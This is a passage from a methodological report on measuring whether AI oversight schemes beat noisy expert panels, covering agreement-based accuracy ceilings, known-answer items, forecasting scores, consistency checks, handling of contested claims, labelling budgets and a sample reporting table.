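Suppose a share c of the experts are right about a particular claim. If we pick two experts at random, allowing the same expert to be picked twice, both are right with probability c². Two right labels always match, so the chance of a match is at least c². Over all the claims, agreement is therefore at least the average of c², which is at least the square of the average of c. The average of c is the experts' average accuracy, so their average accuracy is at most the square root of agreement.

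This argument works however the experts' mistakes are related. Xu and colleagues instead prove the limit pair by pair, assuming that an expert is at least as likely to be right on claims that a colleague gets right as on claims in general. They also use a simpler limit, √A, which leaves out the self-pairs and does depend on that assumption. Suppose five experts with different specialities take turns being wrong, so that exactly one is wrong on each claim. Each expert is right on 80% of claims, but any two agree on only 60%. √A is then √0.6, or about 77.5%, which is below their real accuracy. Including the self-pairs raises the limit to about 82.5%.

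The scheme's agreement with the panel's combined key is the lower limit on its true accuracy, provided that the scheme corrects the key's mistakes at least as often as it repeats them. Agreement and accuracy differ only on the claims that the key gets wrong, where repeating the mistake counts as agreement and correcting it counts toward accuracy. With two labels, the scheme must therefore be right on at least half of those claims.

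Xu and colleagues call this assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. But a scheme that has learned from the experts may do worse than guessing on these claims. In the earlier example, the experts were unanimous on 115 claims, had a lone dissenter on 5 and split three to two on 80. If the majority was wrong on all 80 close splits and right on everything else, the key is right on 60% of the claims and the average expert on 75.5%. A scheme that always gave the majority's answer would match the key perfectly and, given enough claims, pass the test, despite being less accurate than the average expert. This example is extreme, but we can't rule it out from the labels alone.

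### Five experts and 200 claims

For five experts who agree on 75% of claims, the upper limit is √0.8, or 89.4%. If the experimenter had an unlimited supply of claims, a scheme would pass by matching the key on more than 89.4% of them.

With fewer claims, the experimenter has to allow for luck in both figures. Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, under which the probability that the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by more than t in a given direction is at most e^(−2Nt²). For 95% confidence overall, the experimenter can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each figure, so t = √(ln 40 / (2N)). The experimenter adds t to the experts' agreement before taking the square root, and subtracts t from the scheme's agreement with the key.

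For 200 claims, t is 0.096. The experts' limit rises to √0.896, or 94.7%, and the scheme would have to match the key on 94.7% + 9.6% = 104.3% of the claims. Even a scheme that matches the key on all 200 would fail.

| Claims | Upper limit for the average expert | Agreement with the key needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 94.7% | 104.3% (impossible) |
| 500 | 92.8% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
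| 2,000 | 91.1% | 94.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| Unlimited | 89.4% | 89.4% |

Even with 2,000 claims, which would take 10,000 expert labels, the test misses real improvements. If all mistakes are independent, a scheme needs a true accuracy of about 96.5% to match the key on 94.2% of claims. A scheme that is right on 90% of claims is more accurate than the average expert, who is right on 85.4%. But it matches the key on only 88%, so it would probably fail however many claims the experimenter collected.

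The experimenter can make the test less demanding without new labels. Whichever label is correct, the share of experts who are right about a claim can't be larger than the share in the majority. If the experts make independent mistakes, the majority's share averages 85.9%, which is just as safe an upper limit on their accuracy as 89.4%. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a wider margin than necessary, because it allows for the widest possible spread of values. With the 85.9% limit and ordinary confidence intervals, a scheme would pass by matching the key on about 186 of the 200 claims (93%), which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 95%. So 200 claims can be enough to certify a very good scheme, as long as it doesn't repeat too many of the key's mistakes.

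Shared mistakes make the test much harder to pass. When the whole panel is wrong on 10% of claims, the average expert is right on 75%, so a perfect answerer is far more accurate. But the perfect answerer agrees with the majority key on only 86.8% of claims. This is below the 89.4% needed to pass Xu and colleagues' version of the test, so it fails at any sample size. If the limit were based on the majority's share instead, the perfect answerer would exceed it by one percentage point and would need about 8,000 claims to pass.

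Passing the test shows only that the scheme is more accurate than the average individual expert on the panel. The best expert may still be more accurate than the scheme, and so may the panel's majority. For example, a scheme that is right on 95% of claims is more accurate than an expert who is right on 85.4%, but less accurate than a majority that is right on 97.5%. The test cannot detect this, because the majority key agrees with itself on every claim and would also pass.

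### Certificates on real data

Xu and colleagues applied their method to the 10,000 sentence pairs in the test set of SNLI, a dataset about logical relations between sentences. Five annotators had labelled each pair by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The upper limit for the average annotator was 90.4%, and SemBERT, a language model from 2020, matched the key on 91.9% of pairs. Xu and colleagues calculated 99.99% confidence that SemBERT was better than the average annotator. This calculation left out the self-pairs, which lowers the limit to 87.9%. Leaving them out is reasonable for SNLI because its annotators came from a large pool, so two random picks are rarely the same person. An experimenter with a fixed panel of five should keep the self-pairs.

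Another model matched the key on 97.1% of the 1,821 test sentences in SST-2, a dataset labelled for positive or negative sentiment. The limit was 96.0%, but confidence was only 62%, mainly because there were fewer sentences.

Nobody knows the correct labels for either set, so there is no way to check whether these models corrected the annotators' mistakes or repeated them. The models had learned from similar people's labels, so they could well have repeated the mistakes. Xu and colleagues advise anyone who uses the test to collect some true labels and check the assumptions.

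Researchers can also use the upper limit to check a looser claim, that a system is as good as a person because it agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people who graded the same items gave identical grades in 57.6% of comparisons, and an automatic judge matched their majority grade 67.9% of the time. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. That may well be true, but the labels don't show that the judge is more accurate than the average grader, because the upper limit for four people with this level of agreement is 82.6%.

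*PROVE* (2026), a system that decides from images whether a simulated robot has completed its task, comes closer but doesn't pass either. It agreed with the human reference labels on 96.8% of attempts, while a second annotator agreed with them on 95.4% of a random sample. PROVE's rate is higher than the second annotator's, but it is still below 98.8%, the upper limit for two annotators who agree on 95.4%.

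### Known-answer items

The most direct outside check is to hide questions with known answers among the real ones and compare how many the experts and the scheme each get right. The experimenter can write a question whose answer follows from a rule, alter a claim that the documents clearly support, or use a fact from a record that neither the panel nor the scheme has seen. A person outside the panel should confirm each answer. The experts and the scheme then answer all the questions without knowing which ones are part of the check.

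Xu and colleagues built two sets of this kind to test their own assumptions. They generated 100 images with 20 to 40 coloured objects each and asked ten online workers which colour was most common, then did the same for shapes. The computer that drew the images had counted the objects, so the correct answers were certain. The average worker was right on 83.6% of the colour images and 54.2% of the shape images. Both assumptions held. On the shape images where the workers' combined answer was wrong, the weaker of two computer-vision models was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. These percentages fit 11 and 17 out of 19 images, so the result for the weaker model could easily have gone the other way.

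The stronger model also passed the test once more than four workers had labelled each colour image, or more than six had labelled each shape image. The known answers confirmed that the limits were correct, but for a task in which a computer counts objects and a person estimates their number at a glance.

The difficulty is making known-answer items that resemble the real questions. A question whose answer is easy to establish is often easier to answer. An altered claim may contain an odd phrase that a language model notices, or the alterations may all be of one kind. Huang and colleagues' hidden claims were mostly false, which rewarded suspicion. The experimenter can check for these problems in several ways:

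- Compare the experts' agreement on the known-answer items with their agreement on the rest. If they agree on 95% of the known-answer items and 75% of the others, the known-answer items are too easy.
- Ask someone who has not seen the answers to guess which items are planted. They should do no better than chance.
- Use the same mixture of "supported" and "not supported" as in the real questions, as far as anyone can estimate it.
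- Include items that depend on the kinds of evidence experts tend to miss, such as appendices and footnotes.

These checks can show that the planted questions are unrepresentative, but passing them doesn't prove that the panel's shared mistakes on real questions would also appear on the planted ones. If the instructions mislead every expert about one type of claim, the experimenter will find the mistake only if the planted questions include that type.

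The experimenter also needs a fairly large number of items. Suppose the majority key is right on 86.8% of claims, as in the shared-mistake case, and a scheme is right on 95%, with independent mistakes. On 100 known-answer items, only the scheme would be right on about 13, and only the key on about 4. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 4.9% of the time, so 100 items would be barely enough. This comparison is with the combined key, unlike the one in Xu and colleagues' test.

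### Outcomes that arrive later

If the questions are about future events, the experimenter can wait and see who was right. The experts and the scheme should forecast the same events at the same time, with access to the same information, and the experimenter should record both sets of forecasts before the outcomes are known. Researchers usually compare forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

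When this method was first applied to ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions, the experts did better than the models. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121, where lower is better. The best models of 2024 scored about 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. That projection assumes steady progress, so it can't replace a comparison on the same questions.

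*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built on language models as now competitive with expert forecasters. The paper's system scored 0.138 on ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. This score can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' 0.096, because the questions were different and may have been harder.

Researchers sometimes ask a model about past events so that they don't have to wait for outcomes, but the model may remember those outcomes from its training data. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) avoided this in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* by having four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, which began after the models' training data ended. Each model searched for information, then gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The human baseline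 was the betting odds just before each match. These are harder to beat than the average expert's forecast because they combine many people's judgements.

Luck is a bigger problem when scoring forecasts than when scoring answers to factual questions. Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening. A scheme that always says 80% will score 0.01 better on average than an expert who always says 70%. But each score depends so much on the event's outcome that this advantage takes about 250 independent events to reach twice its standard error. An experiment needs even more events if many of them depend on the same election or economic slump, because forecasts of those events tend to be right or wrong together.

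Most of the 200 claims in the running example will have no later outcome to check them against, because the documents already contain whatever evidence there is. A claim that a treatment works may have one if someone runs a larger trial, but somebody still has to decide what the new evidence shows. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used later publications to judge earlier research questions in astronomy, and found that human raters agreed on only 41–44% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.17. Two leading AI models agreed on 67 of 90 items, but they may have misread the record in the same way. The paper recommends using fewer labels, defining each by conditions that a rater can check, and measuring human agreement before scoring any system. For an oversight experiment, this means writing down in advance which later result would count as showing that a claim is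 true.

### A better measurement on some of the claims

For some claims, a more reliable method exists but costs too much to use on all of them. The experimenter might obtain the raw data behind a published study and rerun the analysis, or pay a specialist to spend two days on a claim that the panel judged in twenty minutes. The better method has to add something the panel lacked, such as new data, because otherwise it only adds another opinion to the panel's.

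The experimenter should choose the claims before seeing any results, and whoever measures them should not know the key's label or the scheme's answer. Measuring a random sample of claims gives an estimate of both the scheme's accuracy and the key's. To find out only which is right more often, the experimenter can measure just the claims on which they differ. If the scheme is right on 95% of claims, the expert is right on 85.4%, and their mistakes are independent, they would differ on about 36 of the 200 claims.

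*PROVE* contains a large check of this kind. Robot simulators have built-in rules for deciding whether a robot has succeeded, and these rules often disagreed with PROVE. Annotators watched videos of all 8,677 attempts where the two disagreed, made by four robot-control models, without seeing either verdict. They agreed with PROVE in 8,280 cases (95.4%), and the share was between 94.8% and 95.9% for each model. If the annotators were right, PROVE made 7,883 fewer mistakes than the built-in rules. This is strong evidence that PROVE is more accurate than the rules. It doesn't show how often PROVE is right overall, because the annotators reviewed only the disagreements. It also doesn't show whether PROVE is more accurate than experts, because human judgments were the standard used to check it.

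If the best measurement available to an oversight experiment is a slower human judgement, the experiment can show what experts miss when they hurry, but not what they would miss however much time they had.

Yin and colleagues estimate a system's accuracy without a full answer key, using specialists who can only rule out wrong answers. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A scheme that gives a wrong answer will then choose the ruled-out option a third of the time, on average. If it chooses ruled-out options on 3% of questions, it is probably wrong on about 9%. But if specialists mostly rule out obviously absurd options, a scheme that avoids those options will look more accurate than it is. The method also saves no work on the 200 claims, because ruling out one of two labels gives the answer.

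### Consistency checks

Some mistakes can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. If a scheme marks the claim "the trial had more than 500 participants" as supported and "the trial had more than 300 participants" as not supported, at least one of its answers is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The experimenter picks related questions whose correct answers must satisfy some rule, asks the system all of them, and counts how often its answers break the rule.

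They tested it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a position that has no pawns and no possibility of castling doesn't change who should win. Leela scores positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another case, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black a 0% chance after that move was made. A novice can see that one of those evaluations must be badly wrong. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions made such failures 3 to 6.6 times rarer, but didn't eliminate them.

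To apply this to the 200 claims, the experimenter can write a weaker version of each claim, which must be supported if the original is. If a scheme answers that the original is supported but the weaker version isn't, at least one of those two answers is wrong. If it does this on 10 of the 200 pairs, at least 10 of its 400 answers are wrong, so its accuracy on those questions can't be above 97.5%. The experts can answer the same pairs, which gives an upper limit on their accuracy too.

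Consistency checks can't set a lower limit on a scheme's accuracy, because a scheme that marked every claim "supported" would never break the rule, however many of its answers were wrong. Proving that a scheme is more accurate than the experts requires a lower limit on its accuracy that is above the upper limit on theirs, so consistency checks alone can't prove it. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, similarly points out that experts who agree completely could have any level of accuracy.

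Corrada-Emmanuel's method can detect unreliable grading from very little information. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and could prefer either answer or declare a tie. One declared ten ties and the other three. Using only how often each grader gave each verdict, Corrada-Emmanuel showed that, under any possible answer key, at least one grader was right on at most 46% of the cases of at least one type. This proves that at least one grader was unreliable on some type of case, but not which grader.

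Consistency can still be indirect evidence of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether forecasters built from models of that time followed ten rules of probability. Forecasters that broke fewer rules generally had better Brier scores, and for some rules the correlation was above 0.9. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent did not improve its accuracy.

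Yuan and colleagues found the same gap with a newer model, GPT-5.1. They had it forecast related events, then compared several ways of removing contradictions between the forecasts. Two methods removed every measured violation. One moved the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of probabilities and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. The other used a language model to reconcile the forecasts and made the score 4.0% worse. The most accurate method, a model they trained to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning behind each one, improved the score by 9.3% but left some contradictions in place. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%.

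Consistency checks are also becoming less useful for telling systems apart. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did extremely well on two simple ones. An experimenter who relies on such checks should keep some of the rules secret, because a developer can train a scheme to satisfy known rules without making it more accurate.

### Questions of judgement

Most of these methods assume that there is a correct answer that the experts can miss. For a question of pure judgement, such as which of two well-written essays is more moving, the limits that Xu and colleagues derived have no clear meaning. High agreement with the key would show only that the scheme gives popular answers. No later event will settle the question, and no more expensive instrument can measure the answer. As Corrada-Emmanuel points out, logic can't show whether a test has an answer key.

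Known-answer items are of limited use here. The experimenter can damage a copy of an essay, for example by shuffling its paragraphs, so that the original is better by almost any standard. A scheme that often preferred the damaged copy would clearly be a poor judge. But experts would rarely make that mistake, so these items can't show that a scheme is better than they are at the close comparisons that divide a panel. Where a judgement depends partly on facts, such as how long a product lasts, the experimenter can test those facts separately by any of the methods above.

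Consistency checks remain fully usable when experts disagree about the right answer, as long as people accept the rule being checked. A judge who prefers the first essay to the second and the second to the third should prefer the first to the third, and the order in which the essays appear should not affect the judgment. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, on bail decisions. The model was sometimes more likely to grant bail after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record. Lawyers who disagree about whether that defendant deserves bail can still agree that an extra crime should not help.

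If a scheme breaks fewer of these rules than the experts do, the experimenter can report that the scheme is more consistent, but it could still be applying a standard that every expert on the panel would reject.

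## How to choose questions, compare schemes and report the result

Before the experts label anything, the experimenter has to choose which claims to use, how many experts will label each one and how to compare the schemes. These choices affect the result about as much as the experts' quality does.

### Whether to drop contested claims

Suppose the experimenter tests two schemes on the 200 claims. One is a decomposition scheme, and the other is a single model that answers each claim directly. The panel's votes split as they would if the experts made independent mistakes. The matches with the answer key are invented:

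| Panel's vote | Claims | Decomposition | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to nothing | 91 | 86 (95%) | 85 (93%) |
| Four to one | 78 | 69 (88%) | 64 (82%) |
| Three to two | 31 | 21 (68%) | 15 (48%) |
| All claims | 200 | 176 (88%) | 164 (82%) |

Dropping the 31 claims on which the experts split three to two would raise the ceiling for a majority vote from 97.5% to 99.8%, if the experts' mistakes are independent. It would also cut the decomposition scheme's lead from 6 percentage points to 3.6. If the experimenter kept only the unanimous claims, the lead would be a single claim. Decomposition helps most here on the claims that people find hard, which are the ones researchers want better oversight for.

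Dropping contested items also makes any answerer look better. Elangovan and colleagues give results for a language model on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that five people labelled by how the sentences relate. The model matched the majority label on 89% of the unanimous pairs, 78% of those with four matching labels and 61% of those with three. Its score on all of these pairs works out to about 82%, but a researcher who kept only the unanimous pairs could report 89% from the same answers.

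GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is an example of more careful question selection. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built it partly for oversight research, so they wanted questions that experts could answer but other well-educated people couldn't. Experts in the right field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Later models have scored higher than the experts, so these scores are now mostly of historical interest.

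Rein and colleagues selected a subset called Diamond, made up of 198 questions on which the experts agreed with the question's author and most of the non-experts were wrong. Diamond suits a sandwiching experiment well because its answer key is more dependable and the non-experts still need help. But a good result on it is only weak evidence about questions that experts can't settle among themselves.

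The selection also makes the experts' own score an unreliable baseline, because their answers decided which questions were included. Some questions will have been included because the experts guessed correctly. On a question with four options, two experts guessing at random will both be right one time in 16. New experts would therefore probably do worse on Diamond than the original ones.

Keeping contested claims and reporting them separately is usually better than removing them. The experimenter should remove a claim only if the question itself is faulty, for example because it can be read in two ways or depends on a missing document. The experimenter should decide this before seeing any scheme's answers, and publish the removed claims.

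### Results by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues did this for 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists had marked each X-ray for a dozen findings, such as an enlarged heart, and their majority vote formed the key. Three other radiologists who had read the same images matched the key, on average, 95% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 63% when it split three to two.

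If every radiologist had a 95% chance of being right on every image, an additional radiologist would match even a three-to-two majority about 90% of the time. No single accuracy can produce both the 95% and the 63%, so some images must be much harder than others for all radiologists. This contradicts the simplest assumption behind the calculated ceilings.

The results for "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, show how the comparison with AI models changes with agreement. Gemini 3, which Google has since replaced, was the best of the three models on this finding:

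| Panel's vote | Images | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five to nothing | 345 | 98% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Four to one | 105 | 90% | 77% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Three to two | 50 | 67% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| All images | 500 | 93% | 72% | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The model was 26 percentage points less accurate than the radiologists on the unanimous images, but only 5 points less accurate on the split images. On the split images, all three models had a higher F1 than the radiologists, by 0.01 to 0.03.

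That lead in F1 is not a sign of skill, because a model can get a high F1 by nearly always saying "yes". F1 rises when a model finds more of the positive cases, but it doesn't count negative cases correctly recognised. The panel's majority saw a device in 29 of the 50 split images, so answering "yes" to all 50 would give an accuracy of 58% and an F1 of 0.73. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the models, had exactly those scores. All three models were still behind in accuracy.

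Pooled scores can hide a real difference because they mix claims that separate good answerers from bad ones with claims that barely do. Wrong labels shrink the measured difference, so a contested claim with an unreliable label separates answerers poorly. A larger number of contested claims further dilutes the difference on the others.

Elangovan and colleagues' clearest example is an enlarged heart. Over all 500 images, Gemini 3 and the radiologists had nearly the same F1, 0.66 and 0.68. On the 162 unanimous images, the figures were 0.35 and 0.70, but only 6 of those images showed an enlarged heart. The model found 4 of them and raised about 13 false alarms, so its low F1 depends on very few cases. The model's accuracy was 6 points below the radiologists' over all the images and 7 points below on the unanimous ones, so accuracy already showed a difference over the full set. The experimenter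 should look at both measures and at the number of positive cases behind each figure.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend breaking results down by expert agreement whenever the overall score is below 80%. They justify this threshold by saying that someone tossing a coin has a 2% chance of scoring 80% or more on 30 questions, but the true chance is below 0.1%. The threshold is unnecessary anyway, because the breakdown needs no more labelling once the experts have labelled the claims. In the running example, the decomposition scheme scored 88%, and the breakdown still showed where the scheme had helped.

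They also recommend publishing the number of labels per item and each group's size and share of positive cases, because small groups can give imprecise scores. The decomposition scheme's score on the contested claims, 21 matches out of 31, has a 95% interval from about 50% to 81%.

The experts in the comparison should come from outside the panel. A member of the panel of five would score 100% on the unanimous claims, because the key would match their own answers. For German mammograms, Elangovan and colleagues had no outside doctor, so they used one of the labels that had gone into the key, and it scored 100% where the two original doctors had agreed.

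### More questions or more experts

With a fixed budget, an experimenter can collect many labels on a few items (here, claims) or a few labels on many items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarizes the authors' group's research on this choice. They say the right balance depends on what the experiment measures. To see whether a model matches the majority, adding items usually helps more than adding raters. Researchers often need more than ten raters per item to capture the range of human opinion. With the right balance, they say, about 1,000 labels can be enough.

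The underlying study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), used a simulator fitted to existing human judgements, such as whether a comment was toxic or a chatbot's reply was safe. The simulator produced simulated human labels and answers from two models, one that imitated the humans perfectly and one with some noise added. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of responses per item to find the smallest total number of responses needed to tell the two models apart reliably.

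For the toxic comments, telling the models apart by accuracy took 2,500 responses, one per item. Telling them apart by "total variation" took 1,000 responses, 120 per item. Total variation compares the share of people who chose each label with the share of the model's responses that gave it. On all the two-label data, the design that needed the fewest responses for accuracy used one or two per item. So Korn and Welty's main finding, that three to five raters are often too few, applies to measures of the range of opinion and not to accuracy against a majority vote on a yes-or-no question.

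In another run based on the toxic comments, the total number of responses stayed at 2,500. The better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulated tests when each of 2,500 items had one response, in 70% when each of 500 items had five, and in 65% when each of 250 items had ten.

These numbers don't apply directly to the 200 claims, partly because the simulation used each model's most common answer from several responses per item, while a scheme in an oversight experiment usually answers once. Pandita and colleagues also had no budget to collect new labels and check the results against them.

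*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, used numerical ratings. It found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that as many as 100 could be worthwhile. But Homan and colleagues treated the spread of opinion itself as the truth because they studied subjective questions, which are a different kind of question from whether a document supports a claim.

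A theorem by Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, fits the running example better. They consider two classifiers that each give one yes-or-no answer per item, and labels that are each right more often than not. They proved that, with a large enough budget, one label on each of many items identifies the better classifier more reliably than a majority vote on fewer items. For small budgets, they searched nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no exception.

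Using a vote of three experts instead of one expert's label makes the measured difference between two schemes at most 1.5 times as large. But the same budget then covers only a third as many claims, which makes the random error √3, or 1.73, times as large, so the error grows more than the difference.

The theorem assumes that new questions are free. In the running example, 200 claims with five labels each distinguish two schemes about as well as 361 claims with one label each. Using one label per claim saves 639 labels but requires 161 more claims, so it is cheaper only if preparing a claim and running the schemes on it costs less than about four expert labels. In oversight experiments, each claim often costs more than that, since several people may have to judge every step of every argument, as they did in Ought's experiments.

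A vote of three is cheaper if the third expert is called in only when the first two disagree. Dorner and Hardt mention this option but do not analyse it. By the same calculation, this kind of vote costs less than single labels when an extra claim costs more than about 1.2 expert labels, as it nearly always will if experts have to write the claims.

Dorner and Hardt make an exception for experiments that need a scheme's exact accuracy as well as its rank, and oversight experiments usually need both. One label per claim isn't enough to calculate agreement between experts, estimate the ceiling or report contested claims separately. A reasonable compromise is to have all five experts label a random sample of the claims and to use fewer labels on the rest. Dorner and Hardt similarly advise collecting several labels on a small sample first, to check whether people understand the question the same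 way.

### Whole answers or sub-answers

A decomposition scheme answers every sub-question as well as the final question, so the experimenter could score either. Errors in the sub-labels compound if a scheme has to match all of them, although there are more sub-answers to score and each is easier for an expert to judge. If a claim has five parts and each sub-label is independently right 95% of the time, all five are right on only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of claims. A perfectly correct scheme that had to match all five would therefore seem to fail on almost a quarter of the claims. For all five to be right 95% of the time, each sub-label would have to be right 99% of the time.

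The 77% figure is correct only if mistakes on different parts of a claim are independent. If an expert who misreads a document tends to get several parts of the same claim wrong, the mistakes affect fewer claims and the figure is higher, up to 95%. If no claim has more than one mistake, the figure is 75%.

Sub-labels can also make the key for whole claims lopsided. Suppose a claim counts as supported only if all five of its parts are. For a supported claim, any mistake in the sub-labels changes the result to "not supported", so the key is right 77% of the time. For a claim with one unsupported part, the key is wrong only if the experts mislabel that part and get the other four right, which happens 4% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of claim, the key is right on about 87% overall, close to the 85.4% for one expert who judges whole claims, but most of its mistakes fall on supported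 claims. This would raise the score of a scheme that returns "not supported" too often.

Scoring each sub-answer separately avoids the problem of matching all five, and the ceiling is then 95%. It has other drawbacks:

- A scheme can be right on 95% of its sub-answers and still have at least one wrong answer on a quarter of the claims.
- The score says nothing about whether the sub-questions cover the whole claim or whether the scheme combined the answers properly. In Ought's film-review example, the error was in that last step.
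- Two schemes that split a claim differently have no sub-answers in common, and a model that answers directly has none at all.
- Five sub-answers about one claim are not five independent pieces of evidence. When calculating margins of error, the experimenter should redraw whole claims and not single sub-answers.

The main score should therefore be the share of whole answers that match labels for whole claims. Reporting sub-answer scores as well can show whether a scheme's errors come from reading the documents or from combining what was read.

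### Comparing schemes on the same claims

Two schemes should answer the same claims. Otherwise, one may score higher because its claims were easier or because the answer key was more accurate for them. When both answer every claim, only the claims they answer differently affect the comparison.

Let d be the share of claims on which the two schemes differ, g the true difference in their accuracy, and r the key accuracy. With two labels, exactly one of the schemes is right wherever they differ. A wrong label in the key gives the point to the wrong scheme, but it doesn't change how many claims they differ on. The random error therefore stays almost the same, while the measured difference shrinks to (2r − 1)g. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of claims needed is roughly:

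n ≈ 7.85 × d / ((2r − 1)²g²)

Label noise thus multiplies the number of claims needed by about 1/(2r − 1)². Dorner and Hardt derive a bound that also contains (2r − 1)². When label mistakes are unrelated to the classifiers' mistakes, the probability that the better classifier fails to score higher is at most e^(−n(2r − 1)²g²/2).

Suppose the schemes are really right on 90% and 80% of claims and make independent mistakes, so that they differ on 26% of claims:

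| Answer key | Key accuracy | Multiplier | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1.0 | 200 |
| Majority of five, independent mistakes | 97.5% | 1.1 | 220 |
| Majority of five, shared mistakes on 10% of claims | 86.8% | 1.8 | 370 |
| One expert, independent mistakes | 85.4% | 2.0 | 400 |
| One expert, shared mistakes on 10% of claims | 75.0% | 4.0 | 810 |

If the schemes were tested on separate sets of claims, each set would need to be about as large as the single shared set in the table. Sharing claims saves more if the schemes tend to fail on the same hard ones. If both are wrong on 8% of claims, they differ on only 14%, and about 100 claims are enough with a perfect key.

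Comparing many schemes takes more claims, because one scheme may win by luck, but the number needed grows slowly as schemes are added. In an example from Dorner and Hardt, the labels are right 75% of the time and the best classifier is right on 85% of items. With one label on each of 1,500 items, that classifier would, with 95% confidence, score higher than 17 rivals that are each right on 75% of items.

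All these figures assume that the key's mistakes don't favour either scheme. They may favour one if developers trained it on labels from the same experts. Suppose that, on the 200 claims, the better scheme alone is right on 30 and the worse scheme alone is right on 10, a true lead of 10 points. The worse scheme has learned the experts' habits, so where it is wrong, an expert is often wrong in the same way. One expert's labels are right on 60% of the 30 claims and 95% of the 10. On average, the better scheme then gets credit for 18.5 claims and the worse one for 21.5, so the worse scheme appears to lead. Adding more claims of the same kind would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong result.

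This is an exception to Dorner and Hardt's rule, and extra experts can help. If the five experts' mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right on 68% of the 30 claims and nearly all of the other 10, and the better scheme moves ahead by about one claim. But if each expert is right on fewer than half of the 30 because they share a mistake, a majority vote makes the answer key less accurate. The experimenter can then have independent reviewers judge the 40 claims on which the schemes differ.

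### A reporting table for the 200 claims

A reader can judge a score only if the report also describes the answer key. Reports often leave out how they handled items without a settled label. In their study of translated benchmarks, Thellmann and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.2 could classify the kind of knowledge a question required. On 23 of the 500 questions, three annotators had given three different answers. The model matched the majority on 83.9% of the other 477. They also report a score of 80.0%, which counts all 23 ties as errors. Counting them as correct would give 84.6%. Thirteen of the ties were in Lithuanian, so leaving ties out affected that language much more than the others.

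The table below does the same for the running example, assuming that the experts called half of the claims supported and that two adjudicators agreed on 28 of the 31 contested claims. The decomposition scheme matched the majority's label on two of the three unsettled claims.

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims | 200, none removed |
| Labels | Five experts, each labelling every claim alone |
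| Agreement | 75% of pairs; Fleiss' kappa 0.50; AC1 0.50 |
| Panel's votes | 91 claims unanimous, 78 four to one, 31 three to two |
| Experts' consistency with themselves | 90% on 40 repeated claims |
| Source of the key | Majority of five; adjudicators' label on 28 contested claims; majority label kept on 3 unsettled claims |
| Ceiling if all mistakes are independent | 97.5% for the majority vote, slightly higher after adjudication |
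| Ceiling estimated from the review | 87% (78% to 91%), if the reviewers are right |
| Raw scores | Decomposition 176 (88%); direct answer 164 (82%) |
| Difference on the same claims | 6 points; only decomposition matched on 24 claims, only the direct answer on 12 (p = 0.07) |
| Decomposition by panel's vote | 95% unanimous; 88% four to one; 68% three to two |
| Direct answer by panel's vote | 93% unanimous; 82% four to one; 48% three to two |
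| Decomposition with unsettled claims counted both ways | 87.0% if all 3 are errors; 88.5% if all 3 are correct |
| Review of decomposition's mismatches | 24 reviewed: 14 for the scheme, 10 for the key |
| Audit of claims on which decomposition matched the key | 44 reviewed: 3 labels wrong |
| Decomposition's estimated true accuracy | 89% (80% to 93%) |

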